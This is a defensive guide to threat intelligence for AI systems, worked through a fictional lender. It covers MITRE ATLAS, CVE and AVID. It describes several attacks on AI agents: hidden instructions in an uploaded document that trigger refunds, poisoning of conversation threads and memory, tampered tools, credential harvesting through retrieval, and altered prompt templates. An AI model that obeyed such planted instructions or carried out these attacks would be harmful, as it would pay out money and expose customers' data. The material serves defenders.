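# External threat intelligence for AI used in business processes: which sources matter and how to triage them

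## What threat intelligence means for AI used in business processes

Threat intelligence is information about threats, collected, checked and analysed enough to support a decision. The practice comes from computer security, where teams track which groups are attacking companies like theirs, how those groups get in, which software flaws they use and what traces they leave. The teams use this to adjust their defences.

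Threat intelligence now also covers the AI models and agents that many organisations use to perform or inform a step of ordinary work, such as deciding on a loan or answering a customer. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as reading records, sending messages or making payments. Problems with these systems often appear first at another organisation. For example, a company that has used a hiring tool for one year may not have seen enough applicants to notice that the tool scores older people lower, but a lawsuit against another customer of the same supplier can reveal the pattern.

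*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews how threat intelligence has to change for AI. The things to protect are different: training data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the interfaces through which other programs query a model. The weaknesses are different too. An attacker can poison training data or use prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it in order to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. The review is mostly about attackers, but a business also has to worry about the serious harm an AI system can do without being attacked.

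### An example lender and its inventory

A fictional US consumer lender uses three AI systems: a credit-scoring model it buys, a customer service agent it runs, and a bought tool that ranks job applicants for its recruiters. Before the lender can use outside information, it needs an inventory of these systems that is detailed enough to tell whether a piece of news is relevant to one of them.

| | Credit-scoring model | Customer service agent | Applicant-ranking tool |
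|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates the chance that a loan applicant will default; the score settles most applications | Answers borrowers' questions about their accounts by chat | Orders job applications so that recruiters read the top ones first |
| Supplier | A scoring company, which retrains the model twice a year | Built in-house on a model rented from a large AI developer | A personnel software company, by subscription |
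| Data | Credit bureau file, stated income, past loans | Account records, payment history, messages and uploaded documents | CVs, application forms, the lender's past hiring decisions |
| Permitted actions | Returns a score and the main reasons for it | Reads account records; starts refunds of up to $200 without staff approval | Ranks applicants and hides those below a cut-off |
| People affected | 150,000 loan applicants a year | 400,000 borrowers | 6,000 job applicants a year |

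The ranking tool is the entry most easily left out. If the recruiters subscribed to it without telling the security team, the lender's analysts who saw news of a complaint against the supplier would not connect it with anything the lender does.

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) write in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the method for keeping a list of suppliers' services is the same with AI as without. They ask for more information about data, including where it came from, what consent or contract terms apply to it and how developers transformed it before training.

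For the lender, the purpose row probably matters most. In a post for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton argue that it is better to match outside incidents to one's own systems by intended use than by vendor or model name (*Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, 2026). An inventory line that reads "ranking tool, version 4.2" might be enough for a software audit but would be nearly useless for matching incidents.

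### Four kinds of threat

An attack on AI is an attempt to make an AI system misbehave, leak information or stop. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, uses a working definition from security: an event that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of the systems and information tied to it. Its examples include prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. At the lender, a borrower might upload a bank statement with white text on a white background that instructs the agent to start a refund. Agents now get much of the attention. The draft taxonomy of attacks on AI that NIST released in November 2026 concentrates on them and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

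Attackers can use AI against the lender without touching the lender's own AI. For example, a fraudster can generate convincing payslips, or clone a borrower's voice and ring the call centre. Megas and colleagues think these attacks differ from older ones in their speed, their scale and how easy they are to launch, and they expect many to go undetected until defenders better understand how adversaries use AI.

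Other failures involve no attacker. For example, the customer service agent may send a borrower a message about a fee waiver that does not exist, or the scoring model may become less accurate because the economy has changed since its training.

Raunak and Cihon put malicious use and malfunction into one category, harm that AI causes, and attacks on AI into another. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the report on that workshop, uses much the same division. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now writes instead of "AI".) Two categories may be enough for a national institute planning guidance on incident response, but they are awkward for a lender, which sends forged payslips to its fraud team and a false fee waiver to whoever runs the agent. The fraud team and the agent's operator need different information and have different controls.

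Legal exposure is the possibility that a regulator, a court or a private claimant will hold the lender responsible for what its AI does. It can result from another threat, as when a biased scoring model leads to a lawsuit, but it is also a threat of its own because it can change while the system stays the same. For example, a judgment against another employer can suddenly make the ranking tool much more expensive to keep. The evidence also comes from different places, mostly court files and regulators' announcements, which a security analyst has no particular reason to read. Megas and colleagues limit their draft to cybersecurity, so a lender that based its monitoring on that draft alone would have to add legal monitoring itself.

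### Flaws in code and harms in use

Security teams have a well-tested routine for software flaws. They keep a list of the programs and versions they run, compare it with CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number, and install the supplier's fix. The routine works because, as Kornilova and colleagues put it, a flaw in code is discrete and exists "at rest", meaning that an attacker can find it even when nobody is using the program.

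Many AI harms occur even though the model works as designed. Kornilova and colleagues give the example of a hiring model trained on biased past decisions. The model is working properly, in the sense that it reproduces the patterns in its data. A text generator that makes up a legal citation is also doing what it was built to do, which is to produce plausible text. Harm comes only when someone uses the model for something it cannot do reliably. Suppose the lender's scoring model underrates people who have recently moved to the country. If the lender used the score only to decide who gets an early reminder that a payment is due, the error would lead to a few unnecessary letters. When the lender uses the score to decide loan applications, the same error denies people loans.

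As a result, several habits from software security stop working. Comparing version numbers will not find the problem, because the version is not the cause. Megas and colleagues note that some weaknesses are inherent in a model or its training data and hard to mitigate even once identified, so there may be no fix to install. Krawczyk and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for classifying AI weaknesses that is comparable to CVE and its companion schemes for software.

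Still, much of ordinary threat intelligence applies to AI. The customer service agent runs on ordinary servers and code libraries, which need the usual updates. Some AI flaws can also be found in stored files. Krawczyk and colleagues list malicious model files that researchers found on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and give the digital fingerprint of each file. A team can search its own storage for those fingerprints as it would for a virus.

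Prompt injection falls somewhere in between. It resembles a software flaw in that the language model is susceptible whether or not anyone is using it, but the harm it does depends on what the model is allowed to do. In a tool that summarises public web pages, a successful injection spoils a summary; in the lender's agent, it can expose account records and pay out money. The lender can therefore learn more about this weakness from the permitted-actions row of the inventory than from the model's name.

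### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system, how it could happen, how likely and how harmful it would be, and which controls guard against it. The risk assessment part of the draft by Megas and colleagues covers the same elements under other names. An organisation records its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, estimates likelihood and impact, sets priorities from those estimates, and then chooses and tracks a response.

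Four lines from the lender's threat model might look like this.

| What could go wrong | Path | Likelihood | Cost | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts refunds nobody is owed | Hidden instructions in an uploaded document | Someone will probably try within a year; success uncertain | Up to $200 each time, until staff notice | $200 limit; alarm on the daily total |
| Lender grants loans on false income | AI-generated payslips pass the document check | Already happens, a few cases a month | About $6,000 per loan | Payroll check on loans above $5,000 |
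| Agent gives a borrower wrong information about a debt | The model generates a waiver or a date that is in no record | Weekly, judging by the chats staff review | Small per case; complaints add up | Staff read 200 chats a week |
| Ranking tool places qualified older applicants low | Past hiring decisions in the training data | Unknown; the supplier has shared no test results | Possibly very large: claims by many applicants | None |

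Some lines need much more outside information than others. For wrong answers about debts, the lender's own sample of chats is better evidence than anything it could read about other companies. The lender has almost no evidence of its own about the ranking tool, so a court filing about a similar product could be the best evidence it gets this year.

This layout also gives a test for incoming news. An item (one piece of outside information, such as a new attack method or a regulator's complaint) matters to the threat model if it adds a line or changes a cell. An article on the growing danger of AI fraud does neither, but a report that criminals have begun forging the payroll data itself would change the controls cell on the second line, because the payroll check would be less reliable than the lender thought.

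### The intelligence cycle

Analysts usually describe their work as a cycle of requirements, collection, analysis, delivery and feedback. Requirements come first, and they are the step most worth doing slowly. An intelligence requirement is a question, tied to a named decision, that monitoring should answer. "What are the emerging threats to AI?" is not one, since no answer to it would oblige anybody at the lender to do anything. These three are better:

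1. Has anyone, outside a research test, used text in a document or message to make a customer service agent move money? The head of customer service decides each quarter whether the agent may go on starting refunds without staff approval.
2. Has a regulator or court acted against a lender over a bought scoring model, and over which practice? The chief credit officer decides in June whether to renew the scoring contract without a right to test the model for unequal results.
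3. Has anyone brought a claim over a tool that ranks or hides job applicants, and what evidence of harm did they have? The head of personnel decides before the next hiring round whether to switch off the cut-off.

The questions determine which sources to collect. Megas and colleagues suggest adding AI-specific sources to the usual security ones, including OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks; the AI Incident Database; and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI. They also mention ISACs (information sharing and analysis centers), whose members exchange security information with other firms in their sector. Academic papers deserve more attention than security teams normally give them, because researchers are more likely to publish new prompt injection methods in AI journals than in the usual security outlets. Krawczyk and colleagues judge ATLAS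 and the AI Incident Database the most mature and reliable of the sources they reviewed. All of these sources help with the question about refunds, but they help less with the other two, which require someone to follow regulators and courts.

In the analysis step, someone checks whether the item is true, whether it could apply to any of the lender's systems, and whether an existing control already deals with it. They then rank it against the other items that came in that week. Delivery means getting the answer to the person who makes the decision, in a form they can use. For example, the head of customer service needs two sentences and a recommendation, while the engineer who maintains the agent needs the text of the attack.

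Feedback is easy to skip. If the head of customer service decides that staff must approve every refund, the question about agents moving money matters much less, and somebody should rewrite or drop it. Otherwise the lender will keep gathering information for a decision it has already made.

### Which standards ask for it

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, contains the best-established requirement for threat intelligence, and organisations can seek certification against it. Under control 5.7 of the 2022 edition, an organisation collects and analyses information about security threats to produce threat intelligence. The compliance consultancy GRC Solutions lists this as one of 11 new controls in that edition. The companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, describes three levels of threat intelligence: strategic (how the threat landscape is changing), tactical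 (attackers' methods and tools) and operational (details of particular attacks).

The 2022 edition is current. Organisations with certificates under the 2013 edition had to move to it by 31 October 2025, according to *ISO 27001:2022 Published*, a notice from the certification company Amtivo. A later amendment from ISO (2024) concerns climate action and does not change control 5.7.

The requirement is light. Cisco Talos, the network company's threat research group, calls a programme that meets the ISO definition "not onerous". ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, notes that ISO strictly requires no documentation for the control, though it recommends writing rules on threat intelligence into supplier policies and incident procedures. Control 5.7 covers information security threats in general and does not single out AI, so the lender could probably satisfy it with a programme that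 does not cover the fairness of its scoring model.

NIST's profile is much more specific about AI, but it is still a draft. It applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's voluntary guidance on managing security risk, and one entry in the profile calls for AI-specific threat intelligence. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. It had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in mid-November the project page, by then titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The lender can use the draft's lists of sources and questions now, but it can't yet measure itself against a final text.

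## MITRE ATLAS: how the catalogue of attacks is built and how to read an update

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. Its older catalogue, ATT&CK, describes how intruders break into ordinary computer networks and what they do once inside, and many security teams already organise their work around it. ATLAS has the same layout and much of the same content. When MITRE opened the ATLAS website in June 2021, it took 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK (MITRE release notes, 2021).

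A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as getting in or stealing data. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security analysts, explains the two tactics that ATT&CK lacks. AI Model Access covers how much of a model the attacker can reach. An attacker who can only send a model questions has far fewer options than one who has its weights, and a loan applicant, who sees only the lender's decision and the reasons for a refusal, has fewer still. AI Attack Staging is preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on.

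ATLAS is useful largely because it gives teams a shared vocabulary. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a short review by the software consultancy, reports that teams without one often overlook security risks or treat them as a box to tick. Thoughtworks rates ATLAS only "Assess", its label for things worth exploring. NIST's draft taxonomy also provides common terms, mainly for people who write standards. It sorts attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Flaws in particular products are listed separately, in CVE.

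### The parts of one entry

The techniques under each tactic are ways of reaching that goal. AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) is a useful one to follow. An agent's context is the text its model works from at a given moment: the instructions, the conversation so far and any notes the agent has saved. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines the technique as manipulating this context to change the agent's behaviour persistently.

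The technique has two more specific versions, called sub-techniques. In the memory version, the attacker gets the agent to save an instruction or preference in its long-term notes. In the thread version, the attacker leaves an instruction in the conversation, where the model reads it again with every later message.

PromptRiskDB, an independent site that republishes ATLAS entries, links this technique to the tactic Persistence, which means keeping a foothold. It also lists one mitigation, or recommended defence, called Memory Hardening, which involves protecting the agent's memory from manipulation and stopping poisoned notes from taking effect. The site lists no case study for the technique, though examples may be filed under its sub-techniques. In ATLAS, a case study is an account of one attack, either a real incident or an exercise by researchers, with each step matched to a technique.

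AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) has the opposite gap, since PromptRiskDB lists a case study for it but no mitigation. In this attack, someone tampers with a tool that an agent uses, so that the agent leaks data or otherwise acts for the attacker. In the case study, an attacker stole email through a tampered connector for the Postmark email service. The lender should not assume that a defence or an example doesn't exist just because ATLAS doesn't list one.

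Each technique also has a maturity label, which MITRE introduced with version 5.0.0 in autumn 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red team exercise (a simulated attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident against such a system.

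MITRE labels context poisoning Demonstrated and tool poisoning Realized.

### Comparing two releases

MITRE publishes the whole catalogue as ATLAS.yaml, a structured text file that both people and programs can read. MITRE also offers the data on its code-sharing page in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence, so teams can load it into their existing security software.

In the July 2026 release of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), each technique's entry lists its number, name, description, creation date, modification date and maturity. It also lists the kinds of system the technique applies to (predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI, or "Enterprise" for ordinary IT) and the matching ATT&CK technique, if there is one. The kind of system is a quick first filter. The lender's scoring model is predictive AI, so its owner can skip techniques that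 apply only to agentic AI.

A short program compares two releases by matching their entries by number. An entry whose number appears only in the newer file was added, and one whose number appears only in the older file was removed. For entries in both files, the program lists each changed field with its old and new values.

The raw result needs some cleaning:

- **Names and numbers move.** The May 2026 release, in a copy of the file from MITRE (2026), has techniques called "Poison Training Data" and "Publish Poisoned Datasets". By July the first was called "Training Data Poisoning" and the second had become a sub-technique, AML.T0115.000. A comparison by name would report both as new attacks. A comparison by number gets the first right but still reports the second as new.
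- **The format changed.** In version 5.1.0 of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, from November 2025, the modification date is in a field called "modified_date" and maturity labels are in lower case. The 2026 files use "modified-date" and capital letters. A careless comparison across that break would flag every technique.
- **Modification dates mislead.** Most techniques in the July file have the modification date 27 May 2026, including some whose descriptions are word for word what they were in November. MITRE probably touched them all when it added the kinds of system. The date at the top of the file also still reads 27 May, although the newest entries are from 31 July.

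Even a clean comparison includes trivial changes. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre with corporate members, publishes field-by-field comparisons for ATT&CK, and one change it lists is an extra hyphen in a web address.

The lender should therefore compare only names, descriptions and maturity labels, which keeps the work manageable. Of the 95 techniques and sub-techniques numbered up to AML.T0053 in the July file, nine have a modification date later than May. One is new and eight are revisions.

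The most useful change to find is a maturity label that has moved up to Realized, which means MITRE now has evidence of a real attack. Such changes may be rare. The first 13 entries in the November file, mostly about how attackers gather information, have the same labels as in July.

### Growth and the move to monthly releases

| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
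|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 5.0.0 | Autumn 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 70 | not stated |

The figures for 5.1.0 come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI. The sixteenth tactic in that release, Lateral Movement, means moving from one system to others inside the same organisation. MITRE added it in October 2025, partly because agents often have wider permissions than ordinary user accounts. The July 2026 release, numbered 2026.07, still has 16 tactics.

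MITRE now numbers ATLAS releases by year and month because it has moved to a monthly schedule. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced the change in May. It also described easier ways for outsiders to propose entries and a maturity filter on the website, which lets readers hide techniques that nobody has yet used in a real attack.

The same announcement covered the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report. These reports are meant to analyse major AI security events quickly, so that defenders get advice sooner. In February, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) had already mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS techniques. Organisations can also report incidents to MITRE in confidence through its AI Incident Sharing initiative.

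Monthly releases suit the lender fairly well. An analyst can set aside an hour each month to compare the new file with the last one the team reviewed, so the team should keep a copy of that last file.

### Three techniques and the lender's agent

Version 5.0.0 is a good release to practise on because nearly everything MITRE added concerns agents. For each new technique, the analyst can check which component the attack needs and whether the customer service agent has it. If the component is missing, the attack cannot work on that agent, even if others have demonstrated it elsewhere.

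| Technique | What the attack needs | Does the lender's agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning: memory | Notes that the agent keeps between conversations | No |
| Context poisoning: thread | Earlier messages that the model reads again | Yes |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | A searchable store of internal documents, some with passwords in them | No, but the service team has asked for one |
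| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | A tool that can put data where an outsider can read it | Barely |

Thread poisoning applies because a borrower could plant an instruction in one message and ask a harmless-looking question two days later, when the model reads both. The first line of the lender's threat model lists hidden instructions in an uploaded document as the only path to an unearned refund. The analyst should add earlier messages as a second path and check that any filter on documents also covers chat.

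The exercise also shows that the inventory entry "reads account records" doesn't specify whose records the agent can read. If the agent can open only the account of the borrower it is talking to, a poisoned thread mostly endangers that borrower's data and the refund budget. If it can open any account, the threat model needs another line for disclosure of other people's records.

"RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. In credential harvesting, an attacker asks questions that bring up passwords or access keys left in those documents. The lender's agent has no such document store today, but the service team wants to connect the agent to the staff handbook and the engineers' notes, and engineers do paste passwords into notes. The analyst should record the technique as not applicable,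 with a reminder to review it before anyone connects the agent to those documents.

Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, lists sending emails, creating documents and updating customer records as examples of exfiltration (taking data out). The lender's agent can do none of these, because its only tool that writes anything is the refund function. If a refund includes a free-text note that appears on the recipient's bank statement, an attacker could in theory send data out a few words at a time, but it would be easier to have the agent put the data in its chat reply. This technique doesn't need its own line.

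The same question works for the newest entries. On 31 July 2026 MITRE added Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003). Some model files contain a template that assembles the text the model receives, and an attacker who alters the template can add hidden instructions to every request without changing the model's weights. The lender rents its language model and never downloads a model file, so the technique does not apply to its own agent. It might apply to the applicant-ranking tool, and the lender would have to ask the supplier whether that tool runs on a downloaded model.

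Even if the lender's agent has the component, the attack may fail, so the lender has to try it on a copy of the agent. Cunningham and Dotter describe test scripts that MITRE plans to release publicly for this purpose, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

### Who contributes and what an entry proves

MITRE writes ATLAS with help from companies. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 of them for their part in the project that ended with the April 2026 updates. Five are banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. That is encouraging for a lender, since banks run similar systems and attract similar criminals. At least four of the other companies, including CrowdStrike and Fortinet, sell security products or services.

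Zenity had a large part in version 5.0.0, helping MITRE add what the company calls the first 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques. (MITRE's release notes list 15 additions.) Zenity says they were based on its own research and other published work. The company benefits commercially if buyers regard attacks on agents as a category of threat. That doesn't mean the techniques don't work, but ATLAS probably grows fastest where a contributor has both research to offer and a product to sell, so the number of entries on a subject is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

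The maturity labels are better evidence, but they need careful reading. Among the 95 entries up to AML.T0053 in the July 2026 file, MITRE labels 45 Realized, 36 Demonstrated and 14 Feasible. The Realized count is less alarming than it looks, because 13 of the 45 apply only to ordinary IT and include phishing, stolen passwords and break-ins through a public website, all of which the lender's security team has dealt with for years.

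Six of the 95 techniques apply only to agents. Two of these are Realized, both involving poisoned tools, three are Demonstrated, and one is Feasible. The proportions may differ further down the file, where MITRE has put most of the newer agent techniques.

A technique can also have a different label from one of its sub-techniques. LLM Prompt Injection is labelled Realized, and so is its direct form, in which the attacker types the instruction to the model. The indirect form, in which the model picks up the instruction from a document or other source, is only Demonstrated. AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which the attacker makes an agent use its tools, is also only Demonstrated. The lender's first question was whether anyone outside a test has used prompt injection to make an agent move money. The July file does not support a yes, though an analyst who read only the parent technique's label would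 give one.

ATLAS labels do not always match events. In April 2026 MITRE added Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, the use of fake voices or video to deceive staff, and labelled it Feasible. Yet the entry cites an alleged $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup and a reported $35 million fraud involving a bank manager in Hong Kong. Realized may be reserved for attacks on systems that use AI, whereas these criminals deceived people, but that would not explain why ordinary phishing is labelled Realized. A lender that filtered out everything below Realized would miss deepfake fraud, which is among the AI threats most likely to cost it money.

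An attack may also be much older than its entry, since the creation date shows only when MITRE wrote it up. MITRE added Resource-Intensive Queries on 30 March 2026. In this attack, someone tries to run up the owner's bill or slow the service down by sending a model inputs that take an unusual amount of computing. One of the entry's two references is a 2020 paper on "sponge examples", inputs that make a model use as much energy as possible. A comparison of releases would list the technique as new in 2026, although attackers could have read about it six years earlier.

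For the same reason, the growth of ATLAS reflects how much work MITRE and its partners did and doesn't show whether attacks increased. The number of techniques rose by about half between autumn 2025 and May 2026. By Cunningham and Dotter's count, the project they describe helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

A new entry is therefore good evidence that an attack is possible in principle, and a Realized label is evidence that somebody has carried it out at least once. The entry does not give a success rate or the number of victims, so the lender cannot fill in the likelihood column of its threat model from ATLAS alone.

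### Harms without an attacker

ATLAS has very little on bias, error or unlawful use, because every technique is something an adversary does. Most descriptions begin with "Adversaries may". Bias appears in the entry on training data poisoning, but only as something an attacker introduces on purpose. The entry on external harms, which covers financial damage and harm to users, describes harm caused by an attacker who has got into the system and is abusing it.

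ATLAS provides good coverage of only the first of the four lines in the lender's threat model, the refund fraud. It partly covers forged payslips, because it includes criminals' use of generative AI, but MITRE's separate Fight Fraud Framework, a catalogue of how fraudsters operate, may suit those better. ATLAS does not cover an agent that gives a borrower wrong information about a debt, or a ranking tool that places older applicants low, because neither involves an attacker.

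ATLAS covers only attacks in which the organisation running the AI is the victim, so it leaves out discrimination by a lender against its own applicants, where the lender would be the defendant. Later releases would not fill this gap, because it follows from the catalogue's purpose. A security team's report that it has reviewed its AI systems "against ATLAS" therefore gives the chief credit officer no assurance about fair lending.

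### What ATT&CK added on AI

ATT&CK has begun to cover AI too. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April accompanied version 19, and Hermes Codex, an analyst's site, notes that the release introduced techniques and campaigns in which attackers use AI in live operations. (In ATT&CK, a campaign is a record of related intrusions.)

ATT&CK version 20 followed on 13 October. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The additions include prompt injection and the removal of data through AI agents, according to the Japanese trade article *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

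ATLAS used to cover attacks on AI, and ATT&CK everything else. Prompt injection is now in both, so a team that follows both has to avoid counting it twice. Version 19 of ATT&CK also split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, while the July ATLAS file still has a single Defense Evasion tactic. Anyone who keeps a table matching the two catalogues will have to correct it by hand.

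ATT&CK is more useful than ATLAS for attackers who use AI against ordinary systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious use. Together, the accounts had used AI for all 14 tactics then in the framework and for 482 sub-techniques. The share of these users whom Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

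The breadth is a more reliable finding than the rise. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to classify them and scored the risk with its own method, so the rise may partly reflect which cases its investigators could document.

The lender's security team, which already follows ATT&CK, can handle most of these additions in its usual review of phishing and login controls. It should pass those on prompt injection and data theft through agents to the engineers who run the customer service agent, who probably don't read ATT&CK.

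## Vulnerability records and disclosures by AI suppliers

A vulnerability record describes one flaw in a named product, whereas an ATLAS technique describes a method that might work against many products. The record usually lists the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw, so the lender can check within minutes whether it runs an affected version.

### How a flaw becomes a public record

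Someone who finds a flaw reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that may assign CVE numbers for a defined range of products. Many suppliers are CNAs for their own products. The CNA reserves a number and later publishes a record containing a description and at least one product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the supplier's CNA the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a more senior body in the programme decides, so a supplier can't keep a publicly known flaw out of the catalogue by ignoring it.

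The supplier's own notice, called an advisory, often has more practical detail than the record, such as a workaround for customers who can't update yet. Under the same rules, suppliers that are CNAs must publish their vulnerability information on a page anyone can read without logging in. The lender should subscribe to that page for each product in its inventory.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a flaw: a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and a clear remedy. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attempts on decoy systems, but scanning and researchers' demonstrations do not. A listing therefore shows that someone outside a laboratory tried the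 attack, but not necessarily that any company lost anything. The CVE requirement matters most for AI, because a problem without a CVE number can't get onto the list however often criminals use it.

### A flaw in an agent framework

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), an entry in NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a serious flaw in versions before 1.9.0. Langflow intentionally let people run public workflows without logging in. But it also accepted a replacement workflow from the sender and ran any Python code in it without restriction, so a stranger could run programs on the server.

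NVD received the record on 20 March 2026. CISA added the flaw to its list on 25 March and gave federal agencies until 8 April to deal with it. A lender that reviewed new records once a month could easily have seen this one only after that deadline.

More Langflow flaws followed. The Thai security bulletin *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (ThaiCERT, 2026) covers one that CISA listed in July. A later bulletin, *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (ThaiCERT, 2026), covers another from August, which affects versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0. A team that moved to 1.9.0 in March and did not update after that was therefore running a vulnerable version again.

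The March flaw let strangers run code on a web server and has little to do with language models. The usual routine for software vulnerabilities works well for this, provided that the team knows what software it runs. The lender's inventory is incomplete because it lists the supplier of the agent's language model but not the framework or code libraries around it. It needs another row for components, and the lender has to ask the personnel software company what is inside the ranking tool.

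That row also makes the volume of CVE records manageable. The CVE Program published 48,171 records in 2025, and the Cisco engineer Jerry Gamblin forecasts about 70,000 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). AI tools that search for flaws are adding to the volume. The CVE Program's notes from a July forum (2026) record complaints about duplicate reports, false positives and flaws that an AI tool had made up. One speaker also pointed out that a CVE record identifies a flaw but doesn't indicate whether to fix it first.

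AI developers may soon write some of these records. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can assign CVE IDs to flaws they find in other organisations' software, after a person has validated each flaw.

### AI problems that get no number

The CVE rules define a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. CNAs may not accept or refuse a case solely because the product uses AI. They should not assign a CVE number to behaviour with no security impact or, in general, to the ability to bypass an inherently imperfect defence. The second exclusion probably covers most cases where a prompt injection filter misses one cleverly worded instruction.

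Applied to the lender, the rules give roughly these results:

| Problem | CVE number? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's framework runs a stranger's code | Yes | A security flaw in a public product |
| Hidden text in a document makes the agent start a refund | Only if a flaw in a public product allows it | CNAs should not number flaws in products that were never public, which probably includes the lender's own code |
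| The agent invents a fee waiver | No | No security impact |
| The ranking tool places qualified older applicants low | No | No security impact |

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, found only one entry in NVD about a flaw in a machine learning model as of September 2022. That entry concerned a spam filter that attackers could evade by first copying its model. The situation has changed somewhat since then, but suppliers still disagree about how far the CVE system should extend. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that nearly all real flaws are in the software around a model. It says a CVE should help users find and fix one discrete weakness, and that assigning one because a model can be misled would only restate something true of all models. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, a model whose training data somebody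 poisoned to plant a hidden trigger, because users can identify and remove that particular model file.

The argument is mostly right about what a CVE number is useful for, since a team can't install a fix that doesn't exist. But it also makes whoever builds the application responsible, and for the customer service agent that is the lender. NVIDIA releases models as well as frameworks, so it has an interest in who is held responsible.

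For a company that rents its model, the bigger gap in CVE is what the supplier leaves out. OpenAI's CVE policy (2025) excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), and OpenAI generally assigns no CVE number to flaws on its own servers. Leaving out server flaws is reasonable from the supplier's side, because customers have nothing to install. But if such a flaw exposed borrowers' chats for a week before the supplier fixed it, the lender could check CVE every morning and never learn of it.

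### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts the kinds of problem that CVE leaves out. Its taxonomy has two views. Auditors use the effect view, which sorts problems into security, ethics and performance, and then into finer categories. The lender's ranking tool would come under ethics, as a problem of group fairness, and a scoring model that had become less accurate as the economy changed would come under performance, as drift. Developers use the lifecycle view, which places a problem at one of six stages, from understanding the business need to deployment.

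The lender could usefully borrow these labels for its own threat model, but AVID offers very little news. In March 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange counted 40 vulnerability entries on its site, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. They also found ten reports of concrete cases, five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025.

Even recent reports can describe problems that have been public for years. One report from 2025 covers a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model gave biased results for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]", which someone had already pointed out on Twitter in March 2022. If the lender searches AVID for its scoring model and finds no reports, it has learned almost nothing about the model.

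### What suppliers are willing to hear about

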